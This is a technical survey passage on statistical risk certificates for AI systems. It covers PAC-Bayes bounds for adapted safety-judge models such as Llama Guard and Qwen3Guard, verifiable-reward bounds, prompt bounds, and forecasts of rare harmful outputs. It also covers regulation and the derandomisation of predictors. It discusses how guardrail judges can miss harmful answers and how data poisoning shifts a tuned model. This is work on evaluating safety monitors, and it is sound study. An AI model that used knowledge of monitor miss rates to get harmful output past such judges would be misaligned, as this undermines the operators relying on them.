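To adapt a language model to a task, developers usually freeze the weights of a pretrained model and train an adaptor, a much smaller set of numbers that modifies those weights. In a description-length prior, they can make the frozen model part of the decoder, so the file has to describe only the adaptor. An adaptor of 100 bits adds about 69 nats to the KL divergence, and the frozen model adds nothing even if it has 8 billion weights.

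Pretraining in effect supplies a data-dependent prior, learned from a huge collection of text that someone else assembled. In the experiments on image classifiers, developers often used half of their labelled data to train the prior. Here, the whole certification sample remains available for the bound. The pretraining data may even come from the distribution that the certificate covers, as long as the frozen model is independent of the certification sample.

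A short adaptor is useful only if the frozen model can already nearly do the task. Companies have trained guardrail models specifically to recognize harmful content, and adapting one to a new set of safety rules may take only a small change. A guardrail model can therefore serve as a good prior.

### When the pretrained model has seen the sample

Language models are trained on web text, which often includes public benchmarks, a problem known as contamination. If a benchmark in the pretraining data is also used as the certification sample, the prior depends on the sample and the certificate is invalid.

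Suppose a judge (a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe) errs on 20% of new examples, and its developers certify it on 28,984 examples with an 80-bit adaptor. If the frozen model has memorized the correct labels of a quarter of these examples, the observed error is about 15% and the certificate is 17.6%, below the true risk. Memorizing about 14% of the labels is enough to lower the certificate to 20%. With only 792 examples, the bound is so loose that the model would have to memorize about 73% of the labels to reach 20%. Tight certificates are therefore more sensitive to contamination.

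The LLaMA2 certificates don't have this problem. Their files contain all the weights, and the decoder contains no trained model, so the prior is independent of the sample even if LLaMA2 was trained on the same text. Lotfi and colleagues therefore don't need to know what data its developers used, and they don't know. If the decoder contained the pretrained model, the certificate's validity would depend on how that model was trained.

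A weaker form of the problem arises when a company uses a benchmark to choose which version of a model to release. The released model then depends on the benchmark even if no version was trained on it. If the company had 100 versions, all independent of the benchmark, a union bound would repair the certificate by adding ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but outsiders usually don't know how many versions the company compared. The most reliable safeguard is to collect and label the certification sample after the company has released the weights.

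### Certificates for safety judges

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this idea to guardrail models. A fixed generator, which is a language model or a mixture of models, answers prompts drawn from a distribution, which gives a distribution of prompt–answer pairs. Humans label each pair as safe or unsafe, and the judge's risk is the probability that it disagrees with the label. A certificate for this risk doesn't separate missed harmful answers from false alarms, and it no longer applies if the generator or the distribution of prompts changes.

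They adapted five judges. Two were versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and three were versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. The certification samples came from four public datasets:

- **Egida** has 792 examples of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, with responses from ten different models.
- **OpenAI Moderation** has 1,344 prompts without answers, so the judge assesses only the prompt.
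- **Aegis 2.0** has 28,984 examples, which count as unsafe if either the prompt or the answer is.
- **BeaverTails** has 300,567 examples with answers from a single model, Alpaca-7B.

Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of these datasets being in the judges' training data. They also describe the datasets as standard evaluation sets for such models. OpenAI Moderation has only one public split, and the paper uses 80% of it as the certification sample. If Meta or Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard, chose between model versions by their scores on that split, these certificates would need a correction.

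The adaptors differ mainly in how many numbers they train. Ordinary LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds to each frozen weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. LoRA-XS trains only a small square matrix, placed between fixed factors that it computes from the frozen weights. TinyLoRA goes further and builds this square matrix from fixed random matrices Pᵢ:

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

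Here W₀ is the frozen matrix, and U, Σ and V are the fixed factors. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. In the most compact version, all the matrices in a layer share a single number.

After training, Lamb and colleagues round these numbers to a few levels. At 2 bits per number, each becomes −s, 0 or s, and the file must also store the scale s. Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, so its 32 numbers take 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would take another 512 bits. LoRA-GT, the variant Lamb and colleagues introduce, uses one scale for all the layers, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

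The file also contains the random seed and a few bits that record the chosen settings. The same examples are used to train the adaptor, round its numbers and compute the certificate, which the bound allows.

### What 80 bits cost

The effect of such a short file is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a judge with an 80-bit adaptor has an empirical risk of 20% on 792 examples, and ignore the few bits for the seed and the settings. The decoder also has to know where the file ends, and the code that Lamb and colleagues use for the length takes 11 bits. The total of 91 bits is 63.1 nats. At 95% confidence, ln(2√n/δ) is 7.0, so the right-hand side of the kl bound is

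(63.1 + 7.0)/792 = 0.0885

Inverting the kl gives a certificate of 39.6%. (Their formula is a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once. It equals the kl inversion with a logarithmic term of 6.7 instead of 7.0.)

With only 792 examples, even 80 bits loosen the bound substantially. If the unadapted judge also erred on 20% of the examples, an ordinary test-set bound would certify it at 23.6%, with no penalty because the judge never used the sample. To reach the same certificate, the adapted judge would need an empirical risk below about 8%. On the 300,567 examples of BeaverTails, by contrast, the adapted judge with an empirical risk of 20% would have a certificate of 20.9%.

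The table gives the results for the 0–1 loss, with the range over the five judges:

| Dataset | Examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

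Ordinary LoRA has no certificate column because all its certificates were vacuous. Even on BeaverTails, its shortest files were about 800,000 bits long, or 550,000 nats, more than one nat per example. LoRA-XS had certificates of 21.3% to 24.3% on BeaverTails but at least 96% on Egida. LoRA-GT had the lowest certificate for every judge and dataset.

On BeaverTails, the certificates for LoRA-GT are very tight, at most 1.8 percentage points above the test error. On Egida, they are roughly twice the test error or more. For example, Llama Guard 3 with 1 billion weights has a certificate of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%.

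The judges with lower certificates are less accurate. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than ordinary LoRA's. The worst case is the 1-billion-weight Llama Guard on Aegis, where the error rises from 11.8% to 28.2%. Most of the loss in accuracy occurs before rounding, because so few trainable numbers can't express the change the task requires.

Rounding to fewer bits shortens the file but increases the error, and the best precision depends on the sample size. At 2 bits, rounding raised the error on the certification sample by 6.5 points on average, even after a search for the best scale. At 4 bits the increase was 0.4 points. On Egida and OpenAI Moderation, 2 bits still generally gave lower certificates, because the longer 4-bit file added more to the bound than its lower error removed. On the two larger datasets, the extra bits hardly affect the bound,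 and 4 bits did better.

Lamb and colleagues conclude that the certificate depends more on the adaptor's complexity than on the judge's size. This follows largely from their method, since the formula contains no term for the size of the frozen model. A larger judge gets a lower certificate only if it makes fewer errors or needs a shorter adaptor.

They also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability of harm and the label, which is 0 or 1. This loss matters when an operator blocks an answer only when that probability exceeds a threshold. The certificates are 0.129 to 0.160 on BeaverTails and 0.307 to 0.337 on Egida. A judge that ignores its input and always states a probability of 50% has a Brier loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the labels are, so the Egida certificates are worse than the guarantee for that judge.

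### Would held-out examples do better?

Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with validation bounds, which are test-set bounds computed on held-out training data. They varied the held-out share from 0.1% to 50% and used kl inversion for the validation bounds. With very small shares, the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The validation bounds became tighter than the PAC-Bayes certificates when the share reached about 10% on these two datasets and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points.

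They see PAC-Bayes as most useful for the small datasets, where a competitive validation bound needs a substantial share of the data. But that share is only 79 examples for the Egida sample (ten per cent), 134 for OpenAI Moderation (ten per cent) and 290 for Aegis (one per cent). A developer who can spare that many labels gets a lower certified risk bound by holding them out for validation.

The advantage of held-out data is even larger if the developer uses it to certify a better judge. Ordinary LoRA gave a more accurate judge than LoRA-GT on both Egida and BeaverTails. It has no useful PAC-Bayes certificate, but a test-set bound doesn't depend on the length of the file. On Egida, the largest Qwen3Guard with ordinary LoRA erred on 19 of the 196 test examples. Its test-set certificate is about 17.5% at 95% confidence, with a correction for choosing the best of six LoRA settings. The same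 model with LoRA-GT has a PAC-Bayes certificate of 36.0%. On BeaverTails, the test-set certificate for ordinary LoRA is 14.7%, and the PAC-Bayes certificate for LoRA-GT is 16.9%.

In a further experiment, Lamb and colleagues chose between nine LoRA-GT settings for the smaller Llama Guard, using either the PAC-Bayes certificate or the error on a 10% validation set. On Egida, choosing by the certificate gave a shorter adaptor with a test error of 20.4% and a PAC-Bayes certificate of 39.4%. Choosing by validation error gave a longer adaptor with a test error of 16.8% and a certificate of 56.8%. But a developer with a validation set does not need PAC-Bayes to certify the second judge. If that judge also erred on about 17% of the 79 validation examples, a kl bound corrected for the nine settings would give about 33%.

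Lamb and colleagues object that validation bounds don't explain why a judge generalizes, since two adaptors with the same held-out error get the same bound even if one is a thousand times longer. Dziugaite and colleagues made a similar objection to test-set bounds. Neither objection matters much to someone who only needs a guarantee.

### Certifying generated answers

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies the model that writes the text, rather than a judge that evaluates it, for tasks where a program can check the answer. During training, the model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, and it receives a reward if the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. The certificate is a lower bound on accuracy, the probability that the model's answer to a new problem passes the check.

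The difficulty is that a language model draws its tokens at random, from probabilities that depend on the adaptor. Zhu and colleagues use the standard Gumbel-max trick to separate this randomness from the model. At each step, they add independent noise from a fixed distribution to the model's score for every possible token and choose the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the adaptor, so the usual argument for description lengths applies.

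With n problems, k answers to each and an adaptor of C bits, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − (1 + 1/√k)·√( (C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

They used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Training a very small adaptor directly with reinforcement learning worked poorly, so they first trained a teacher with a large LoRA adaptor. A student with a TinyLoRA adaptor then learned to imitate the teacher, token by token, on answers the student had written. The teacher adds nothing to the bound, because only the student's final file counts. The student has 3,984 trainable numbers, which they rounded to five levels and compressed.

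| Task | Training problems | Adaptor, bits | Certificate below student's accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 11 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 8 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6 points |

The last column follows from the formula. It includes 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random 4,096 problems, with 64 answers to each, and not on the whole training set. They report the same range of 6 to 11 points and certificates 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy. When they recomputed the bound for database queries from the three-level reward used in training, they certified an accuracy of 56%. The student's accuracy was 64% and the untrained model's was 4%.

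Unlike the next-token bounds, these certificates apply to generated text, but they cover only the property that the program checks. A solution can pass its tests and still contain a security flaw, and a model can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning.

Contamination could affect the result for general knowledge. The training problems for that task include MMLU and ARC, well-known public benchmarks released years before Qwen3.5-4B. The certificate is valid only if neither the model's pretraining nor its selection depended on these problems.

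A test set would again have been better for certification alone. If Zhu and colleagues had kept their 4,096 problems, less than 1% of the data for any task, out of training, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a certificate 1.9 points below the observed accuracy. They could also have certified the teacher this way, instead of a student that retained only 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

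### Prompts as adaptors

Developers can also adapt a model by writing a prompt, without changing any weights. A second language model can supply the prior, because it assigns a probability to every possible prompt. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that probability, so short, natural wording keeps the divergence small.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this on ETHOS, a dataset of online comments that annotators labelled as hate speech or not. They searched automatically for the prompt with the lowest bound for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The prior was the probability of the prompt after a short text explaining that the task was to detect hate speech. The search found "Is this hate speech?", with a prior probability of about 1 in 37 million, or 17.4 nats. This prompt erred on 13.1% of 160 examples and on 11.2% of the test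 data. The bound certified an error rate of at most 46.8% at 90% confidence.

When the search optimized only for accuracy, it found a much longer prompt that listed race, religion and other characteristics. This prompt's error on the examples was only 8.7%, but its divergence was 83.3 nats and its bound was vacuous. Its error on the test data was 14.1%. This may be a sign of overfitting, but Madras and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap.

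Inverting the kl with the same numbers lowers the 46.8% bound to about 37%. However, the search tested promising prompts on more examples than poor ones, so the sample size depended on earlier results and a strict certificate needs a correction. Allowing for every sample size up to 160 adds 5.1 nats and raises the bound to about 40%.

Madras and colleagues also tried a data-dependent prior. They optimized an introductory text to make successful prompts from an earlier search more probable. The resulting prompt had the lowest test error, 10.4%, but a bound of 69.5%. That bound is valid only if the earlier search used different examples.

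Here too, a simple test-set bound does better. A handwritten prompt from the same study, "Does this input contain hate speech?", erred on 17.5% of its test examples. If someone wrote that prompt without looking at the data and it had the same error rate on 160 examples, the bound would certify an error rate of at most about 24.5%.

### Counting comparisons

*Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptation by the information that training extracted from the data, instead of listing the adaptation's numbers. The method proposes a change to a pretrained model, compares the changed model with the best one so far on the whole dataset, and keeps only the outcome of the comparison. The next proposal depends on the earlier outcomes and on a random seed fixed in advance, so b comparisons with two possible outcomes each can lead to at most 2ᵇ final models, however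 many weights each change affects.

The union bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for losses between 0 and 1,

|R − r| ≤ √( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 300 comparisons on 10,000 independent examples, the risk is within 10.3 percentage points of the empirical risk at 95% confidence. The list of outcomes serves as a 300-bit file, and the pretrained model and search procedure serve as its decoder, so contamination of the pretrained model would invalidate this bound too.

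The bound covers the average loss of the final model on the distribution that supplied the examples. With a somewhat larger penalty, it also covers every model tried along the way. Labiad and colleagues separately limit the effect of poisoning, where an attacker corrupts some of the data. Suppose each comparison is a majority vote over n preferences, and the attacker can change m of them each time. The probability that this changes the final model is at most b(2m + 1)/√(2πn), where b is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 preferences per comparison, one of them corrupted, this limit is below 100% only for 83 comparisons or fewer.

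## How small a risk can be certified, and which risk?

The lowest PAC-Bayes certificate in the experiments above is about 1.6%, for recognizing handwritten digits. An operator whose system could injure someone may want a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

### Trials without a failure

If a fixed model has no failures in n independent trials, the zero-error formula gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its failure rate at 95% confidence. Evaluators therefore need about 30,000 failure-free trials to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million for 1 in a million. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials for the 1 in 10,000 limit.

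A model has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it gets through 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Evaluators can improve its chances by planning a longer test that tolerates some failures. With 170,000 trials they can allow ten failures, and the same model passes about 75% of the time. They have to fix the number of trials in advance, because otherwise they could stop whenever the failure count happened to be low enough to pass.

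A PAC-Bayes certificate takes more data. Suppose the posterior makes no errors on n examples and the developers want to certify a risk of at most R*. The kl bound then requires

KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ≤ −n·ln(1 − R*)

For small R*, the right-hand side is almost exactly n·R*. With 100,000 examples and a risk limit R* of 1 in 10,000, it is 10 nats. The logarithm on the left is 9.4 nats at 95% confidence, so learning from the sample can move the posterior only about half a nat of KL divergence from the prior.

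If the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior can be at most 0.55 nats, the prior must put at least 57% of its probability on models that already get all 100,000 examples right. If both distributions are Gaussians with the same variance σ² over a million weights, training could move each weight by only about a thousandth of σ.

With a million examples, the budget is 89 nats, or 129 bits. The previous section's 80-bit adaptors add 63 nats, so they would fit. But this budget requires the adapted model to make no errors on the million examples, and those judges erred on more than 13% of their test data. Ten errors in a million would reduce the budget to 56 nats, and fifty to 5.

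The table shows how many error-free examples each limit requires at 95% confidence. The last column uses the divergence of Dziugaite and Roy's best network.

| Limit | Fixed model, test-set bound | PAC-Bayes, 0 nats | PAC-Bayes, 63 nats | PAC-Bayes, 5,144 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 690 | 7,100 | 513,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 94,000 | 735,000 | 52 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 12 million | 76 million | 5.2 billion |

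If the limit on risk is strict, the prior must therefore be almost the same as the final model, unless the certification sample is very large. Developers with a million examples could instead hold back 30,000 as a test set and train on the other 970,000, with no restriction on how much the model learns from them.

### Severity and the average loss

The 0–1 loss counts a rude answer the same as an answer that gets someone killed. Developers who want to distinguish them have to assign them different losses before seeing the sample. For example, they might give the worst failure a loss of 1 and a minor one a loss of 0.01. A certified average loss of 0.0001 then allows the worst failure once in 10,000 uses, or minor failures once in 100.

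Such weights are value judgements. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) discuss a detector for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Counting a missed cancer more than a false alarm by a fixed factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, an assumption they note is ethically controversial.

The certified cost also depends on the largest possible harm. Suppose a failure can cost up to €1 million, and the developers divide every cost by that amount to get a loss between 0 and 1, as the bounds require. After 30,000 trials without any cost, they can certify an average cost of at most €100 per use. If a failure could cost €100 million, they could certify only a limit of €10,000 per use from the same trials.

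If the loss has no maximum, the sample alone gives no upper bound on the average loss. A failure that happens once in a million uses will probably not occur in 30,000 trials, yet it adds a millionth of its loss to the average, and that loss could be any size. Bounds for unbounded losses need a further assumption, such as a known limit on the variance of the loss, and the sample can't confirm that assumption for events it doesn't contain.

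### Errors that matter more than others

Overall error is especially misleading when the important cases are rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. Suppose 60 people in a random sample of 30,000 have melanoma. The program would miss all 60, but its test-set certificate would still bound its overall error at 0.27% with 95% confidence.

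The best certificate for a safety judge has the same weakness. Lamb and colleagues certified one judge's overall error on BeaverTails at 16.9%, but they don't report how many harmful answers it missed. If q is the share of harmful answers, the overall error is

R = q·(miss rate) + (1 − q)·(false-alarm rate)

so the certificate limits the miss rate only to 16.9% divided by q. If half of the answers are harmful, the judge may miss up to 34% of them. If a quarter are harmful, it may miss up to 68%. If fewer than 16.9% are harmful, the certificate is compatible with a judge that passes every answer.

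Evaluators can certify the miss rate directly by using only the harmful cases. In an i.i.d. sample, these are independent draws from the distribution of harmful cases, so the usual bound applies with their number in place of n. A detector that found all 60 melanomas in the sample above would have a certified miss rate of at most 5%. To certify 1%, evaluators need about 300 harmful cases without a miss. If only one case in 1,000 is harmful, they must label about 300,000 random cases to find that many.

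Writing the harmful examples by hand is much cheaper, but the certificate then covers the distribution of handwritten examples, which may be easier to recognize than the ones users produce.

A PAC-Bayes bound on the miss rate also divides the KL divergence by the number of harmful examples. Suppose a sample the size of BeaverTails had about 3,000 harmful examples, or 1% of the total. A judge with an 80-bit adaptor that caught all of them would have a certified miss rate of at most 2.3%. A judge that also caught all of them but had not used the sample would have a test-set certificate of 0.1%.

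Certifying risk for separate groups of users poses a similar problem. The EU's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems to report accuracy both overall and for relevant persons or groups. To certify with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% in every one of ten groups, evaluators need about 530 error-free examples from each group. Combining properties such as age, sex and ethnicity quickly increases the number of groups.

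The miss rate also matters when developers use a judge to count another model's failures. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the developers need twice as many unflagged answers to certify the same limit. They also have to know the judge's miss rate on that model's answers.

### From a rate to a number of failures

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a certified failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows up to 100,000 failures a day on average, and a rate of 1 in a million allows up to 1,000.

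To certify that a system will average at most one failure in N uses, evaluators need about 3N failure-free trials, so the test is larger than the deployment it covers. For a billion uses, they need about 3 billion trials, each with a reliable label.

Splitting the risk into stages doesn't avoid this. Suppose a chatbot writes a harmful answer at most once in 1,000 times, and a judge misses at most one in 1,000 of those harmful answers. Then at most one answer in a million is harmful and gets past the judge. Certifying each rate at 97.5% confidence takes only about 3,700 trials without a failure. But testing the judge requires 3,700 harmful answers from this chatbot, which would have to write about 3.7 million answers to produce that many at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

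### What a regulator might ask for

A certificate can show that a system meets a risk limit only if someone has set that limit. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all call for evidence of safety without specifying how much risk is acceptable. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

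They propose a certificate in two stages. First, a public authority sets the permitted failure rate and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as sensor noise or glare. The developer then tests the system with two existing statistical tools, neither of which needs access to the model's weights:

- **RoMA** applies random disturbances to one input and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and uses the fitted distribution to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
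- **gRoMA** repeats this for randomly chosen inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but report no measurements. They write that the developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the sample size is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. At a billion inputs per second, the test would take 73 years. Counting failures directly would take 4.6 billion trials with none observed. If each trial were an hour of driving, that would be more than 500,000 years.

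The units don't match either, since the limit is per hour and gRoMA's result is per disturbed image. If a camera takes ten images a second and one misread image counts as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

RoMA can report very small probabilities from few samples only because it assumes that scores are normally distributed. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 normal scores is typically a little over three above it. A normality test on those 1,000 scores therefore provides almost no evidence about the distribution six standard deviations out. Levy and Perl cite comparisons in which RoMA came within one percentage point of exact results for small networks, and within 0.17 points for a language model's robustness to typing errors, but even 0.17 points is 1.7 million times the proposed limit of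 10⁻⁹.

They acknowledge that language models' scores often fail the normality test when the disturbances are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then doesn't hold. One of their remedies is to choose a different range of disturbances for which the scores are normal, but the certificate would then no longer cover the typing errors. gRoMA also tests only inputs that the model classifies correctly before any disturbance, so its result leaves out mistakes on undisturbed inputs.

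Levy and Perl's claim about regulation is correct for the AI Act's accuracy requirement. Under *Recital 74*, a system should have "an appropriate level of accuracy" in light of its intended purpose, but no number is given. The Act does require developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, but it does not specify the values. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards being prepared to describe procedures and leave the choice of metrics and thresholds largely to developers. Levy and Perl also describe the Act as moving into full enforcement, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

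Rules for particular products can be more specific. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires an overall validation target. Manufacturers must show that the automated system will not increase the risk to occupants and other road users compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria for this regulation.

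A comparison with human drivers provides a numerical target once someone has measured their risk. If manual driving led to one serious crash per million hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 million crash-free hours to certify the same rate at 95% confidence. It would need more hours to account for uncertainty in the human crash rate, and separate evidence for each scenario. The regulation permits validated simulation, but not as a substitute for the required physical tests.

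Levy and Perl explain that certification of conventional flight software relies on reviewing the code and tracing every requirement through development. Aviation's confidence comes from this process, not from billions of random test flights. Nobody can inspect a neural network's weights in the same way, so adopting aviation's number would not by itself provide comparable evidence.

### Forecasting rare failures

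Jones and colleagues try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they estimate how often the model would produce a particular harmful output if it answered that query many times. Even a query that the model almost always refuses has some probability of producing that output, so a test without failures still yields information about which queries came closest to causing one.

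Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the most dangerous queries. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the most dangerous query's −ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, so that −ln p has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third twice more, the most dangerous query in 100,000 has a p of about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this relation to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

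The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

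A certificate can't cover risks as small as the forecast does. A thousand queries without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 0.3% at 95% confidence. Knowing that the failure probability p was zero for every one of them wouldn't improve this, because some other kind of query, too rare to be in the sample, might always cause a failure. The forecast, unlike a certificate, rules out such queries by assuming that the tail continues in the same pattern. The method gives no uncertainty estimate, and nothing limits its error if the assumption is wrong.

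The evidence for the pattern also comes from tests much more limited than real deployments. Jones and colleagues made predictions for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, although they believe the method would extend to billions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme-value theory to forecast the worst of a set of unseen queries. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly assigned 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to the test and 70% to a simulated deployment. The simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of the test, and because the split was random, nearly every request in it would also have appeared in the test in different words.

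Forecasts can still help developers decide what to fix before release. Jones and colleagues also propose using them after release by tracking the highest p among real queries and estimating how long a deployment can continue at low risk. Developers could then compare each forecast with what happened and correct the fitted pattern as data arrive.

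## Does the certificate cover the system that is deployed?

A risk certificate holds for one predictor and one distribution of inputs. Developers often certify a randomised or compressed version of a model and release a different version. After release, users may also send inputs unlike those in the certification sample.

### From a random predictor to a fixed one

Most PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks bound the average risk of a Gibbs predictor, which draws a network at random for each prediction. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives breast cancer diagnosis as a case where random predictions are unacceptable, because a patient has to get one consistent answer.

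One fixed alternative is the weighted vote of all the models in the posterior ρ, whose risk is at most twice R(ρ). Leblanc and Germain derive this factor of two from an identity that also explains when it is too pessimistic. Let a be the average share of the posterior's weight that errs on inputs where the vote is right, and let b be the same average on inputs where the vote is wrong. Then R(ρ) = b·R(vote) + a·(1 − R(vote)), which gives

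R(vote) = (R(ρ) − a) / (b − a)

At least half of the weight errs whenever the vote is wrong, so b is at least 1/2, and a is at least zero. The vote's risk is exactly 2R(ρ) when b = 1/2 and a = 0, which means that none of the weight errs when the vote is right and exactly half errs when it is wrong. In the earlier example with 60,000 images, the factor of two turned 15.4% into 30.8%, but the vote's risk would be 13.9% if a were 5% and b were 80%.

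Leblanc and Germain use only the voting weights to find better lower limits for a and b. For example, if three models have equal weight, at least two must be wrong for the vote to be wrong, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. With thousands of models of tiny weight, the factor stays close to 2. Their bounds are up to twice as tight as common alternatives, but accuracy is sometimes lower.

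The C-bound combines R(ρ) with D, the probability that two models drawn independently from ρ disagree about an input. For two classes and R(ρ) below 1/2, it is

R(vote) ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(ρ))² / (1 − 2D)

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* that the C-bound is better than the factor of two if D is larger than R(ρ). In the example, the two bounds are equal at D = 15.4%. The C-bound gives 20% at D = 20%, and zero at D = 26%, the value for independent errors. However, networks drawn from a narrow Gaussian posterior agree on most inputs, so D is small and the factor of two is the better bound. For the CIFAR-10 network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified at 16.7%, the factor of two gives 33.4%.

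Developers would often prefer to release the network at the centre of the posterior. For linear classifiers with a Gaussian posterior, symmetry makes the central classifier equivalent to the majority vote. This equivalence doesn't hold for neural networks in general, so the vote's factor-of-two bound doesn't apply to the central network.

The developers can also draw one network h from the posterior, keep it and use Catoni's single-draw bound, which replaces the KL divergence with ln(ρ(h)/π(h)). If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same variance and the divergence is 5,000 nats, this logarithm has a standard deviation of 100 nats. A draw whose logarithm is two standard deviations above the average would raise the example's certificate only from 15.4% to 15.7%.

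The logarithm in Catoni's bound varies with the draw, which makes the bound hard to minimize during training. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that depends on the whole posterior and not on the draw. The paper calculates that certifying a single network adds only about 0.002 to the right-hand side of the kl bound for 5,000 examples, but this figure covers only the logarithmic terms. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is twice the KL divergence, which would raise the certificate in the example to 23.4%. The increase is small when the prior is already good. With 30,000 examples, an empirical risk of 1.3% and a KL divergence of 3 nats, the certificate rises from 1.6% to 1.8%. For networks with learned priors,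 a single randomly drawn network can therefore be released with only a slightly higher certified risk.

Bastian and colleagues apply the same idea to votes by drawing one set of voting weights and keeping it. If they also learn the voters from data, they split the sample in two and use each half to train the voters for the other. This produces two votes, and the bound covers a weighted average of their risks. With equal weights, a 10% certificate allows one vote to have a risk of 20%, so a developer who releases only one of them doesn't have a 10% guarantee.

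### From a surrogate to the original model

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the original model unchanged and certify a simpler surrogate. Whenever the original model f errs, either the surrogate h errs too or the two models disagree. It follows that

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree)

Any valid certificate can bound the first term. The developers bound the second by counting disagreements on fresh examples and applying the exact binomial test-set bound. These examples need no labels, but they must not have been used in training either model.

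For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for validation and a fifth of the rest for measuring disagreement, which leaves 10,800 and 9,000 images for the second purpose. These are the resulting bounds for the original networks at 99% confidence, depending on the surrogate:

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset, with a test-set bound | 1.79% | 17.36% |
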